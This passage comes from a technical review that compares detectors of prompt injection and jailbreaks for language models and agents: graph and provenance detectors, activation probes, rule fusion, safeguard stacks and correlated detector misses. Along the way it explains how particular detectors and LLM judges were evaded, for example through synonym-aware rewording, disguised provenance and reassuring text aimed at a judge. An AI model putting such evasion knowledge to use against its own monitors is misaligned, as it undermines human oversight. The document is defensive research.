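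This comparison changes too much at once to isolate the effect of the graph. Besides the graph, GuardNet has a strong encoder, Longformer, and thorough training on labelled examples of the same attacks. Forough and colleagues credit the graph for the improvement, but they report no version without edges and no ordinary classifier on the same Longformer vectors. The results would look the same if the encoder and the training labels had produced the entire improvement.

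The data may also have been easy to classify. One attack generator mutates 77 jailbreak templates. Forough and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts for training and testing but don't say whether they kept variants of one template in the same part. GuardNet reached an F1 of 0.955 when trained on prompts about financial news and tested on prompts about films, and did even better in the other direction. This shows it doesn't depend on the topic, but the same attack method produced both sets, so GuardNet could still have learned that method's typical wording.

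The graph slows classification. On the longest prompts, GuardNet took about 790 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 13 for TextDefense. An ablation without edges would show operators whether any of that time was justified.

### A graph of agents

When language model agents work together by exchanging messages, an attacker who compromises one may mislead the rest. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the compromised agent. It represents the agents as nodes in a graph, with edges between those that communicate.

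Both levels of the "bi-level" detector use text, and neither uses structure. One encodes an agent's messages as whole sentences, and the other encodes individual word fragments. The detector tracks the theme of the discussion as it develops, scores how far each agent departs from it at both levels, and combines the two scores. The word-fragment level also shows which words made an agent look suspicious.

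The detector needs no labelled examples of malicious agents. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, it still performed almost as well as supervised methods in four test settings, including attacks through tools and through poisoned documents. It also did better than earlier unsupervised graph detectors.

Those earlier detectors mostly use sentence-level text, so the comparison tests whether finer-grained text analysis helps a detector that already has a graph. Pan and colleagues make a reasonable case that it does, because a compromised agent may write sentences that look normal overall and differ in only a few words. But a comparison among graph detectors can't show whether the graph is useful, because they all use one. A text-only baseline would need the same messages from all the agents, without the record of who communicates with whom.

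The preprint also reports that a single trained model stayed accurate when the agents were connected in different ways, while other unsupervised graph detectors were less stable, and attributes this to the finer text encoding. If that is right, the detector may depend fairly little on the connections. An experiment like Song and colleagues' random rewiring could test this.

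## Experiments that combine separate detectors

Song et al. and Zavrak tested combinations by removing parts of detectors that they had trained as a whole. Operators often face the simpler choice of whether to add another detector alongside a text classifier that is already running. Experiments with late fusion and cascades fit this situation better, because the original detector can stay as it is.

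A graph built from an agent's log can add new data to a combined detector, but keyword rules and activation probes do not. The best-controlled experiments mostly test rules and probes, while the graph systems are more ambitious but were tested with weaker controls.

### Rules added to an encoder

Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned RoBERTa, froze it, and fed its attack probability into a logistic regression together with their rule-based score, IBVS. Because RoBERTa stays frozen, any change in the results must come from the rules and the logistic regression that weighs them.

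In one version, the logistic regression receives only the IBVS total. In another, it receives a separate number for each family of rules, so it can learn its own weight for each. For example, it can learn new weights for a fake "system:" label, which adds 3.1 points to the IBVS total, and for an instruction to play a role, which adds 1.2.

They trained on 694 prompts, 504 of them attacks, and chose thresholds on another 149. They repeated this on three random splits of the same pool. Three outside test sets played no part in the fitting or tuning:

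- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca
- 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system"
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a benchmark by the company Qualifire

| Outside set | Measure | RoBERTa alone | With IBVS total | With separate rule scores |
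|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.436 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Harmful requests | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Attack-like harmless prompts | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.279 |
| Attack-like harmless prompts | AUROC | 0.834 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Standard injections | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.118 |
| Standard injections | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.801 | 0.812 |

On the harmful requests, the main outside set, the rules raised the TPR from 0.436 to 0.456, which is about eight more attacks detected out of 384. Akinrele and Gowda describe the rise as notable, but it could easily be ordinary variation, since the standard deviation across splits is 0.044 for RoBERTa alone and 0.026 for the combination. A 1% limit on false alarms also allows only three among 384 harmless prompts, so a handful of prompts determines the result.

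A small gain is what one would expect on this set, because IBVS gives few points for a harmful topic.

The rules made a bigger difference on the set with attack-like harmless prompts, but only when the logistic regression received the separate scores. The TPR rose from 0.111 to 0.279, which is about 57 more of the 339 attacks. But AUROC fell, and at an FPR of 10% the combination caught fewer attacks than RoBERTa alone (0.532 against 0.569). Apparently the rules moved some blatant attacks to the top of the ranking but made the rest of the ranking less accurate. An operator with a very strict limit on false alarms might still prefer the combination, but three splits are not much evidence that it helps.

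The training data may explain part of this. On test prompts from the same pool as the training data, RoBERTa classified 96% correctly, and adding the rules did not change its average accuracy or macro-F1. A fusion layer fitted to such data has very few examples of encoder errors, so it can't learn much about when the rules should override the encoder.

Akinrele and Gowda also added crude keyword flags to their word-frequency model. Each flag is 1 if the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase, such as a reference to the system prompt or an instruction to disregard rules. On the set with attack-like harmless prompts, adding the flags cut the TPR at 1% FPR from 0.232 to 0.011, or from about 79 attacks caught to about 4. AUROC dropped from 0.923 to 0.778, so the flags worsened the ranking of many prompts, not just a few near the threshold.

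The flags respond to exactly the words that NotInject puts into harmless prompts. On the original pool, they raised AUROC from 0.896 to 0.920, and they also helped on the harmful requests, so a developer who tested only on those prompts would have kept them. Replacing the flags with better rules might have avoided the problem, but the versions with IBVS also kept the flags, and none did better than 0.013 at the same limit.

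Changing the text model often mattered more than adding rules. DeBERTa alone reached 0.352 on the attack-like harmless prompts, though with a standard deviation of 0.19, and did worse than RoBERTa on the harmful requests. Akinrele and Gowda also tested an off-the-shelf injection classifier without retraining it. It caught 33% of the standard injections at an FPR of 5%, slightly more than either fused version, but 0.3% on the attack-like harmless prompts at the same limit. A text detector's training data seems to matter at least as much here as whether the detector is combined with rules.

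### An engine with seven techniques

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes a larger collection of added signals. The open-source engine, prompt-shield, started with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Munirathinam proposes seven techniques from other fields and has built four:

- An alignment detector measures how closely a passage lines up with known attack phrases, with allowance for synonyms. Biologists use the same kind of method to compare gene sequences.
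- A style detector looks for an abrupt change in the writing, which may mark the start of planted text.
- A fatigue tracker becomes stricter with a source that keeps sending inputs just below the threshold.
- Decoy tools serve as traps for an agent that has started to follow an attacker.

The alignment and style detectors only process the passage differently, but the fatigue tracker adds new data because it keeps a record of what the same source sent before.

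The most informative test uses 50 business documents that had no role in designing the detectors. A language model generated them from templates, and 30 contain a paraphrased injection. The style detector had a perfect F1 on Munirathinam's earlier synthetic benchmark but an F1 of 0 on these documents. The combination of style, alignment and regular expressions caught 22 of the 30 attacks (a recall of 0.733) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents, for an F1 of 0.815.

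With only 30 attacks, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The style detector caught nothing by itself, so the alignment detector and the regular expressions probably accounted for all the detections. The result is better evidence of the danger of trusting a detector's own benchmark than of the value of combining seven techniques.

The alignment detector's separate results follow the pattern that Akinrele and Gowda found with keyword flags. On one public set of injections, it raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 without any new false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. On NotInject's 339 harmless prompts, it raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. An operator whose users often write about system prompts or ignored instructions would notice the extra false alarms.

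Munirathinam also rewrote attacks to exploit the style detector's failure to flag short inputs. The style detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the full engine still caught all 20 rewritten attacks. Without its fine-tuned text classifier, the engine caught 14. This shows that one detector can compensate for another's known weakness. But the attacks were adapted only to the style detector, not to the whole engine, so this was a fairly easy test of the combination. In another experiment, an attacker who knew the alignment detector's synonym table reduced that detector's detections from 19 out of 20 to none.

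### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran a much larger experiment, in which they averaged the log-odds of an activation probe and a separate text classifier. They compared the combination with each detector alone at the same rate of false alarms. The experiment tests whether two ways of processing the same text can complement each other. It doesn't test a graph detector, because the probe has no record of tool calls or data flow.

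The probe is a linear classifier on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model. It scores a response while the model is still writing it. This complicates training because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If training pushed the score up at every position in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores.

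Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the log-odds over 16 neighbouring word fragments and giving position t the weight

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

in the training loss, where z_t is the averaged log-odds at that position and the sum covers all positions. If an exchange had just two positions, with log-odds of −3 and 3, the weights would be about 0.002 and 0.998. The harmless opening then hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same weights put most of the penalty on a confident false alarm. Dropping either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse.

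Cunningham and colleagues tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contained no exchanges from these people. They set every detector, and every combination, to refuse 0.1% of a large set of ordinary conversations, so that no combination could score better merely by refusing more often.

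At that setting, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe did better than an extra-small text classifier and almost as well as a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the outputs of the probe and the small classifier lowered the attack success rate well below that of either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although the extra-small classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

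Consistent with this result, the probe's scores across the attack exchanges had a lower rank correlation with the small classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probe picks up complementary signals, but a rank correlation covers all the attacks, including the easy ones that every detector catches. Only about 100 of the 7,000 exchanges (1.4%) got past the probe, and whether the other detectors missed the same ones would be more informative. Alotaibi and Ahmed's miss correlation measures this overlap directly.

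The advantage might also come partly from model size. The probe uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers come from smaller models. The probe's training labels came from another classifier, fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, although ordinary labels worked about equally well. A useful control would be to average the small text classifier with one as large as the protected model.

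Choosing the weights on the test set probably doesn't explain the improvement, since equal weights did almost as well. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, a problem that can be missed in an average over ordinary conversations.

They then paid people to attack several complete systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

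| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The version with the probe has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If this version were no more robust than the cascade of text classifiers, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different models. The clearest gain is in efficiency, since the version with the probe needed about an eighth of the computing power of the cascade without it. The evidence that the combination is more robust comes from the 7,000 fixed exchanges, in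 which nobody was attacking the combination itself.

### A text classifier and a conversation graph

*Defensive AI for Customer Service Chatbots* (Boyce, 2025), a master's project, comes closest to simply adding a graph detector to a text encoder. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifies prompts, and a graph neural network models how the prompts in a customer's session relate to each other. The chatbot with minimal defences had a detection accuracy of 52%. The text classifier raised this to 87%, and adding the graph network raised it to 95%.

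An increase of eight percentage points would matter in practice, but it is hard to interpret because the graph network receives the session's history, while RoBERTa receives only individual prompts. The earlier turns alone might produce the gain, as they produced most of the gain in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

Accuracy also counts missed attacks and false alarms together, and a customer service operator needs to know them separately. Boyce rightly presents the system as a proof of concept. It shows that a student can build such a combination and run it with a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the graph itself contributes anything.

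### Agent-Sentry's cascade

Agent-Sentry, the cascade by Sequeira and colleagues, uses a richer graph. It targets indirect prompt injection, so it assumes the user is honest.

The agent must state where each argument of a tool call came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. A program turns these statements into a *provenance graph*, whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. Each edge is labeled with the argument it supplied.

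A provenance graph helps with the payroll example, where the leak and the legitimate errand look identical in Zavrak's graph. It adds an edge showing where the recipient's address came from, which is the user's request in the errand and the file in the leak. A structural detector can therefore tell the two sessions apart without interpreting the planted line.

XGBoost computes a risk score from 17 features of the graph, including the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the length of the longest chain of untrusted retrievals behind any argument. The agent's account of its sources may be wrong, so one feature records whether a value appears word for word in an untrusted document.

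An action whose score falls in the undecided middle third of the range goes to an allowlist, which approves sensitive values that come from trusted sources and appeared in past harmless sessions. If the allowlist can't approve the action, a language model judge decides. The judge receives the user's request, the proposed action, the source of each argument and short excerpts from untrusted documents.

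Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in bills.txt. The account number comes from this untrusted file and has never appeared before, so neither the graph nor the allowlist can determine whether the payment is legitimate. The judge can check that the user asked for this payment and that the file contains an ordinary bill. If the file ended with an instruction to pay a different account, the judge should block the payment. But Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing fake invoice could go undetected, because it contains no suspicious instruction.

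Their own dataset has 3,299 harmless sessions and 2,081 successful attacks on seven agents. They kept all paraphrases of a user task in the same fold, but they reused attacker goals across many user tasks, so the training and test folds can share those goals.

| System | Harmless sessions allowed | Attacks blocked | Decisions made by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% | 3.1% |
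| Cascade with hand-written structural tests | 89.3% | 95.3% | 31.0% |
| Judge alone, tuned prompt | 98.0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Judge alone, simpler prompt | 82.0% | 75.5% | 100% |

The XGBoost cascade blocks slightly more attacks than the tuned judge alone but also more harmless sessions, so it isn't clearly more accurate. Its advantage is speed, since it adds about 0.07 seconds to an average session, while the judge alone adds 2.4 seconds. An operator who could accept the delay might well prefer the judge.

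The judge alone isn't a text-only control either, because its prompt includes the source of every argument and so contains much of the provenance graph's information as text. The experiment therefore compares two ways of combining structure and text. A judge without the provenance information would show how much structure adds, but Sequeira and colleagues don't report one.

They warn against relying on a judge alone, because its performance depends heavily on the prompt. The table supports this but probably exaggerates the prompt's effect. The simpler prompt also tells the judge not to be too paranoid, which makes missed attacks more likely. Half of the attacks target the banking agent, where the share of attacks blocked fell from 98.7% to 61.2%.

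Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. With the judge removed, XGBoost and the allowlist left 3.1% of sessions undecided and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless sessions they decided. The judge can't reverse those blocks, so the full cascade should wrongly block about 6% of harmless sessions, but the reported figure is 3.6%. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the discrepancy leaves the judge's contribution uncertain.

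### Agent-Sentry on other data

Sequeira and colleagues also tested their system on 670 sessions with the original tasks from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The XGBoost cascade, trained only on their own dataset, still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it allowed just 64.4% of harmless sessions. The version with hand-written tests blocked 95.0% of attacks and allowed 79.1% of harmless sessions.

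The main difference is how users phrase their requests. In the public benchmarks, users often tell the agent to take every detail from a file, as in the bills.txt example, so a harmless payment has the same provenance as a hijacked one. In the authors' own dataset, most requests name at least one important detail, such as the account number, which makes the structural signal much clearer. The authors argue that this phrasing is more realistic. They may be right, but an operator would need to check this against real requests.

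The headline result on the public benchmarks is better, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless sessions allowed. For that result, Sequeira and colleagues fitted the structural tests and the allowlist to the same sessions they tested on, to match rival systems whose policies also cover the whole benchmark. With separate training and test sessions, 93.2% of attacks were blocked and 87.1% of harmless sessions were allowed.

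The results were much worse when Song and colleagues adapted all three layers to the data they had collected for testing GRAD:

| Dataset | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 29.3% | 17.2% |
| MemoryGraft (memory poisoning) | 27.2% | 13.2% |
| MINJA (memory poisoning) | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned tools | 15.8% | 7.6% |

On MINJA, the adapted cascade blocked 2 of 75 attacks and was more likely to block a harmless session than an attack.

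Song and colleagues list several gaps in their adaptation. Their data don't record the source of each argument, so they approximated it from the structure of the graph. They used a different language model as the judge, and their labels only approximately identify which action in a session is the attack. They left out their multi-turn dataset because its logs don't distinguish retrieving information from acting on it.

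The missing sources seriously handicap Agent-Sentry, because nearly everything in it depends on them. Song and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own detector, so they had less reason to tune it than its inventors did. The results show that an operator can't expect the published performance from logs that lack provenance for each argument, but they don't show that Agent-Sentry fails on its intended task.

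Decomposition attacks also violate one of Agent-Sentry's assumptions, because the attacker is the user. The arguments can come from a trusted source, and the judge checks whether an action serves the user's request, so a harmful action that the user asked for can pass both tests. In a separate evaluation, Song and colleagues found that the adapted structural classifier alone caught 74.1% of decomposition attacks at an FPR of 15.5%, far more than the full cascade. The two runs may have used different thresholds, but the judge could well have cleared many of these attacks because the user had requested the actions.

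On poisoned tools, the structural classifier alone had the same rates as the full cascade, so the allowlist and the judge apparently made no difference.

### Several judges

A developer can also combine text detectors alone, using a mixture of language model judges. The judges may differ in training, size and prompt, but they all read the same material. The system averages their ratings or takes a majority vote.

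Different judges can still make different mistakes. Sequeira and colleagues gave the simpler prompt to two Qwen models. On the banking agent, the larger model blocked 61.2% of attacks and the smaller one 87.2%. On an office agent, the larger one blocked 96.8% and the smaller one 53.7%.

The two models ran separately, but their results set bounds on how a combination would perform. If either model could block an action, the pair would stop at least 87.2% of the banking attacks and 96.8% of the office attacks. The pair would also block at least 25.1% of harmless banking sessions, because the smaller model alone blocks that many. Requiring both models to flag an action would avoid most of those false alarms, but would stop at most 61.2% of the banking attacks. A weighted average might give a better compromise, though a developer would have to tune it on separate data.

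Adding more judges doesn't help when the text they read lacks the fact they need. If they see only the proposed email and not where the recipient's address came from, each has to guess whether the user supplied it. They also all read the same text planted by the attacker, so wording that misleads one judge could also mislead the others.

A provenance graph depends much less on wording. Sequeira and colleagues delivered attacks to their agents in three phrasings, including one that began with "TODO", and Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of the successful attacks, depending on the phrasing. However, all three phrasings are standard templates, and none disguises where a value came from. An attacker who knew about the graph would probably try to disguise the source, for example by getting the agent to report the user's request as the source of a planted address.

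## Measurements of whether detectors miss the same attacks

The value of a second detector depends on how many attacks both detectors miss, but few experiments count these shared misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most thorough attempt to measure the overlap. Their results also show that a correlation between misses can easily mislead.

### Seven safeguards around one model

They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

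- A *likelihood filter* blocks prompts with stretches of text that the model finds very improbable.
- A *token-anomaly statistic* looks for odd strings without using a model.
- A *guard model*, a separate network with 8 billion parameters, classifies prompts and responses.
- Two *probes* read the protected model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.
- A *priming prompt* encourages the model to refuse harmful requests.
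- A *perturbation aggregator* makes four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, has the model answer each, and returns an answer from the majority, which may be to refuse or to comply.

The test used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The main attack was an automated search that varied the text around each request over many rounds and kept the versions that brought the model closest to complying. The search took into account the safeguard it faced. An attack succeeded only if the prompt got past the safeguard and an automated grader judged the model's response harmful.

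The table includes a second attack, in which another language model reads the responses and rewrites its own prompt. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless requests that got no answer.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
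| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed ask three questions about such a stack. Do the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors a new prompt to each? Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt? How often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack? The joint-miss formula applies only to the second question, but operators mostly care about the third.

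### The same requests, attacked separately

For the first question, they recorded which requests succeeded against each safeguard and correlated the records. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, the correlation (φ) ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 and averaged 0.585. Taken alone, these values suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

In a control experiment without a safeguard, three runs of the same attack correlated with each other at an average φ of 0.620. Because there was no safeguard to bypass, this correlation can only come from the requests, the search and the grading.

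For example, suppose an attack always succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, never succeeds on 10, and succeeds half the time on the other 30. Each run succeeds on 75 requests on average. Two runs both succeed on an average of 67.5 requests, compared with about 56 if the runs were independent. That gives a φ of 0.6 with no safeguard involved.

Five of the 15 pairs had a φ above 0.620, but none exceeded it by more than 0.026. The three control estimates ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and a typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so no pair was distinguishable from the control. One author also relabelled 618 responses by hand, mostly ones that were difficult for the automated grader. With these labels, the control was 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

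Alotaibi and Ahmed then adjusted for request difficulty, which they measured by how often the attack succeeded on each request without a safeguard. The average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. A statistical model fitted to all the runs put this share at 83%.

These results don't show that the safeguards fail independently. Independent failures would have a φ of zero, but φ is near 0.6 for these pairs. If two safeguards each let 73% of attacks succeed, both would fail on 53% of requests if their failures were independent, but on 65% at a φ of 0.585.

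The control helps identify the cause of the overlap, but an operator loses the same protection whether two mechanisms share a flaw or some requests are easy to get answered. With only 100 requests, the intervals are also too wide to rule out a moderate shared weakness.

The low φ values for the guard model's pairs, between 0.014 and 0.110, are not good evidence that the detectors miss attacks independently. The guard model let 3% of attacks succeed and the likelihood filter let 72% succeed. With rates that unequal, φ can't exceed about 0.11. The measured value for this pair is 0.110, which means that practically every attack that got past the guard model also got past the filter, so the filter added practically nothing.

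### The same prompts

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their searches and ran every safeguard on all of them. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the prompts, so the model gave its usual answers in both cases. The two safeguards therefore had a φ of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. Each also had a φ of 1 when compared with using no safeguard.

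The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether two detectors have the same blind spot or are both inactive.

Whether a safeguard is inactive depends on its threshold and on the attack. The filter, the token-anomaly statistic and the probes were set to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that setting, the middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the prompts optimised against it. It also blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Lower thresholds might have shown more differences between the safeguards, but would have caused more false alarms.

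For 18 of the 21 pairs, each safeguard's φ with the unprotected model was enough to predict the pair's φ to within 0.04. The other three pairs combine two of the guard model, the priming prompt and the aggregator, the safeguards that change the output most. The φ values of these pairs were only 0.015 to 0.055 lower than predicted. Each search was run only once, so there is no estimate of how much these figures would vary.

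### The assembled stack

For the third question, the attack targeted several safeguards at once. The table compares its success rate with a predicted rate, which is the share of requests that succeeded against every one of those safeguards in separate attacks.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All except the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
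| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The prediction was too optimistic for every stack without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain the whole gap for the pairs. A request that succeeds half the time may fail in one of two separate attacks for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. In their undefended runs, one run succeeded on 74% of requests, but two runs would both have succeeded on only about 67%. This 7-percentage-point gap is about as large as the gaps for the pairs, and it grows with the number of runs.

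Comparing each combination with its best member is more useful to an operator. No pair did better than its stronger member alone, so the second safeguard added overhead without a measurable benefit. Combining all six weaker safeguards did help, lowering the attack success rate from 0.65 to 0.57. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded too rarely to show whether the other six helped.

Interactions are a better explanation for the false refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, so the predicted refusal rate for the stack was 0.60. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Every test used the same harmless requests, with no attack search to add variation. The priming prompt and the aggregator both alter how the model responds, and together they can cause refusals that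 neither causes alone.

If the safeguards had refused requests independently, the predicted refusal rate would have been 0.81. The lower figure of 0.60 means they tended to refuse the same requests, so adding more safeguards should have caused fewer extra refusals. Interactions between the safeguards cancelled this benefit. The stack refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

### A different attack and a different model

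The second attack let the attacking model try a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. As expected, it did much worse than the first against six of the safeguards, but its success rate against the guard model was higher, at 0.19 rather than 0.03.

The smaller search can't explain that increase. The first attack surrounds a request with text that the guard model detects as a jailbreak attempt, while the second rewrites the request to appear harmless. Against the guard model, 55 attempts succeeded only with the second attack and 6 only with the first. The guard model would still be the obvious choice after testing with the first attack, but that test greatly overstates its protection against the second.

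The result for pairs did hold for the second attack. The control φ was 0.296, and only one pair without the guard model exceeded it, by 0.030. Request difficulty accounted for 48% of the association, down from 71%.

On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests without a safeguard. The three control runs gave φ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which vary too much for a comparison. The third run removed the basis for concluding that no pair exceeded the control, as the first two runs alone would have suggested.

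On this model, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, yet its φ with the unprotected model was 0.965. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A probe can therefore block many attacks and still add very little protection, and an operator would notice this only by running the blocked attacks against the unprotected model.

The method works only when safeguards fail fairly often, since otherwise there are too few failures to correlate. Both models are small and old, and all the attacks are single-prompt jailbreaks. The seven safeguards work on text, token statistics, activations or the model's responses, and none scores a session graph or any other record of an agent's actions.

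### Text detectors with the same blind spot

Biswas tested whether injection detectors respond to the structure of an attack or mainly to harmful wording. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, which comes from a different developer. Some documents contained a politely worded instruction with no obviously harmful content, such as telling a model to answer in another language when the user had asked for a summary. The detectors' average attack scores on these documents were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003, respectively.

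The two products seem to miss this attack for different reasons. ProtectAI-v2 scored the same kind of instruction 0.523 on its own, so the surrounding document lowered the score. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction, but 0.600 with meaningless filler of the same length. The larger Prompt Guard 2 scored the instruction 0.001 even without a document, apparently because the wording looked harmless.

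ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model each missed 104 of 150 injections of this type, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model missed 145. Two detectors that each miss 104 of 150 attacks must share at least 58 misses, and would share about 72 if their errors were independent. The miss rates alone therefore don't show whether the errors are correlated within this type of attack.

Some correlation between detectors' errors is almost unavoidable when attack types are pooled. ProtectAI-v2 missed only 14% of jailbreaks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed only 1%. In an equal mix of jailbreaks and these injections, φ would be about 0.40 even if the two detectors' errors were independent within each type. Littlewood and Strigini's model predicts this effect when easy and hard attacks are pooled.

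A language model judge missed 81% of the same injections, largely because its threshold had been chosen on direct injections and was too high for these. The judge could still separate most of them from harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.424 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.625 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. Some of the shared misses might therefore disappear at a lower threshold.

Biswas also found that adding text to the attacks that assured the judge the content was safe raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%. The same text lowered the miss rates of two classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 from 68% to 19% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 56% to 4%. A combination needs complementary errors like these, although an attacker who knew about both types of detector would presumably leave the text out.

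Giving a judge more of the same kind of text may not help it detect attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks spread over several sessions and compares a judge that reads one session at a time with one that reads the full log. When an attacker rewrote the messages to present each step as authorised work, both judges accepted the explanation. The full-log judge still relied on how the user described the activity.

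### Models from different developers

An operator might try to avoid shared errors by using models from different developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examines the wrong answers of 38 models on ten question-answering benchmarks. It also cites earlier research in which models from different leading developers chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

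For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models are each wrong half the time, independently. Both are then wrong in a third of the cases where at least one is wrong. If two wrong models pick the same wrong answer half the time, we would expect them to give the same wrong answer in one sixth of the cases where at least one is wrong. If the observed share were one quarter, κ would be 0.10.

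Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. After adjusting for how often each character occurs, they sorted the pairs of models by similarity. The average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

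Choosing models that write differently might reduce shared errors somewhat, but the relationship is weak. The rank correlation between difference in writing and κ was −0.216 after adjusting for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning. Difference in meaning alone did not predict κ, which was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

These figures don't transfer directly to attack detection. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, and two models may tend to pick the same one. A detector can get an attack wrong in only one way, by calling it harmless.

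*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a detector should have blocked. Three Claude models and GPT-5.5 judged each action, so three of the six possible pairs combined different developers. In all six pairs, the two models' misses were significantly correlated, with a median φ of 0.43. Using judges from different developers evidently doesn't make them fail independently on this task either.

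Detectors of AI-written text show a similar pattern. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the misses of two detectors from different developers had a correlation of 0.27 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.43 for two detectors from the same developer. The false alarms of the pair from different developers were nearly independent, with both detectors flagging 5,278 of 1.77 million human-written pages when 5,422 would be expected under independence. This is a bad combination for an operator who flags a text when either detector fires, because the second detector catches fewer of the first one's misses than it would if misses were independent, and its false alarms mostly add to the first one's.

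### Rules and language model judges

Yang also tested a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in the text of a proposed action. The rules overlapped much less with the judges than the judges did with each other. The median φ between the rules and a judge was 0.014, and none of the four correlations was significant.

The difference in joint misses is large. In the following comparison, Yang counts an action referred to a human reviewer as caught.

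| Pair | Misses of each | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
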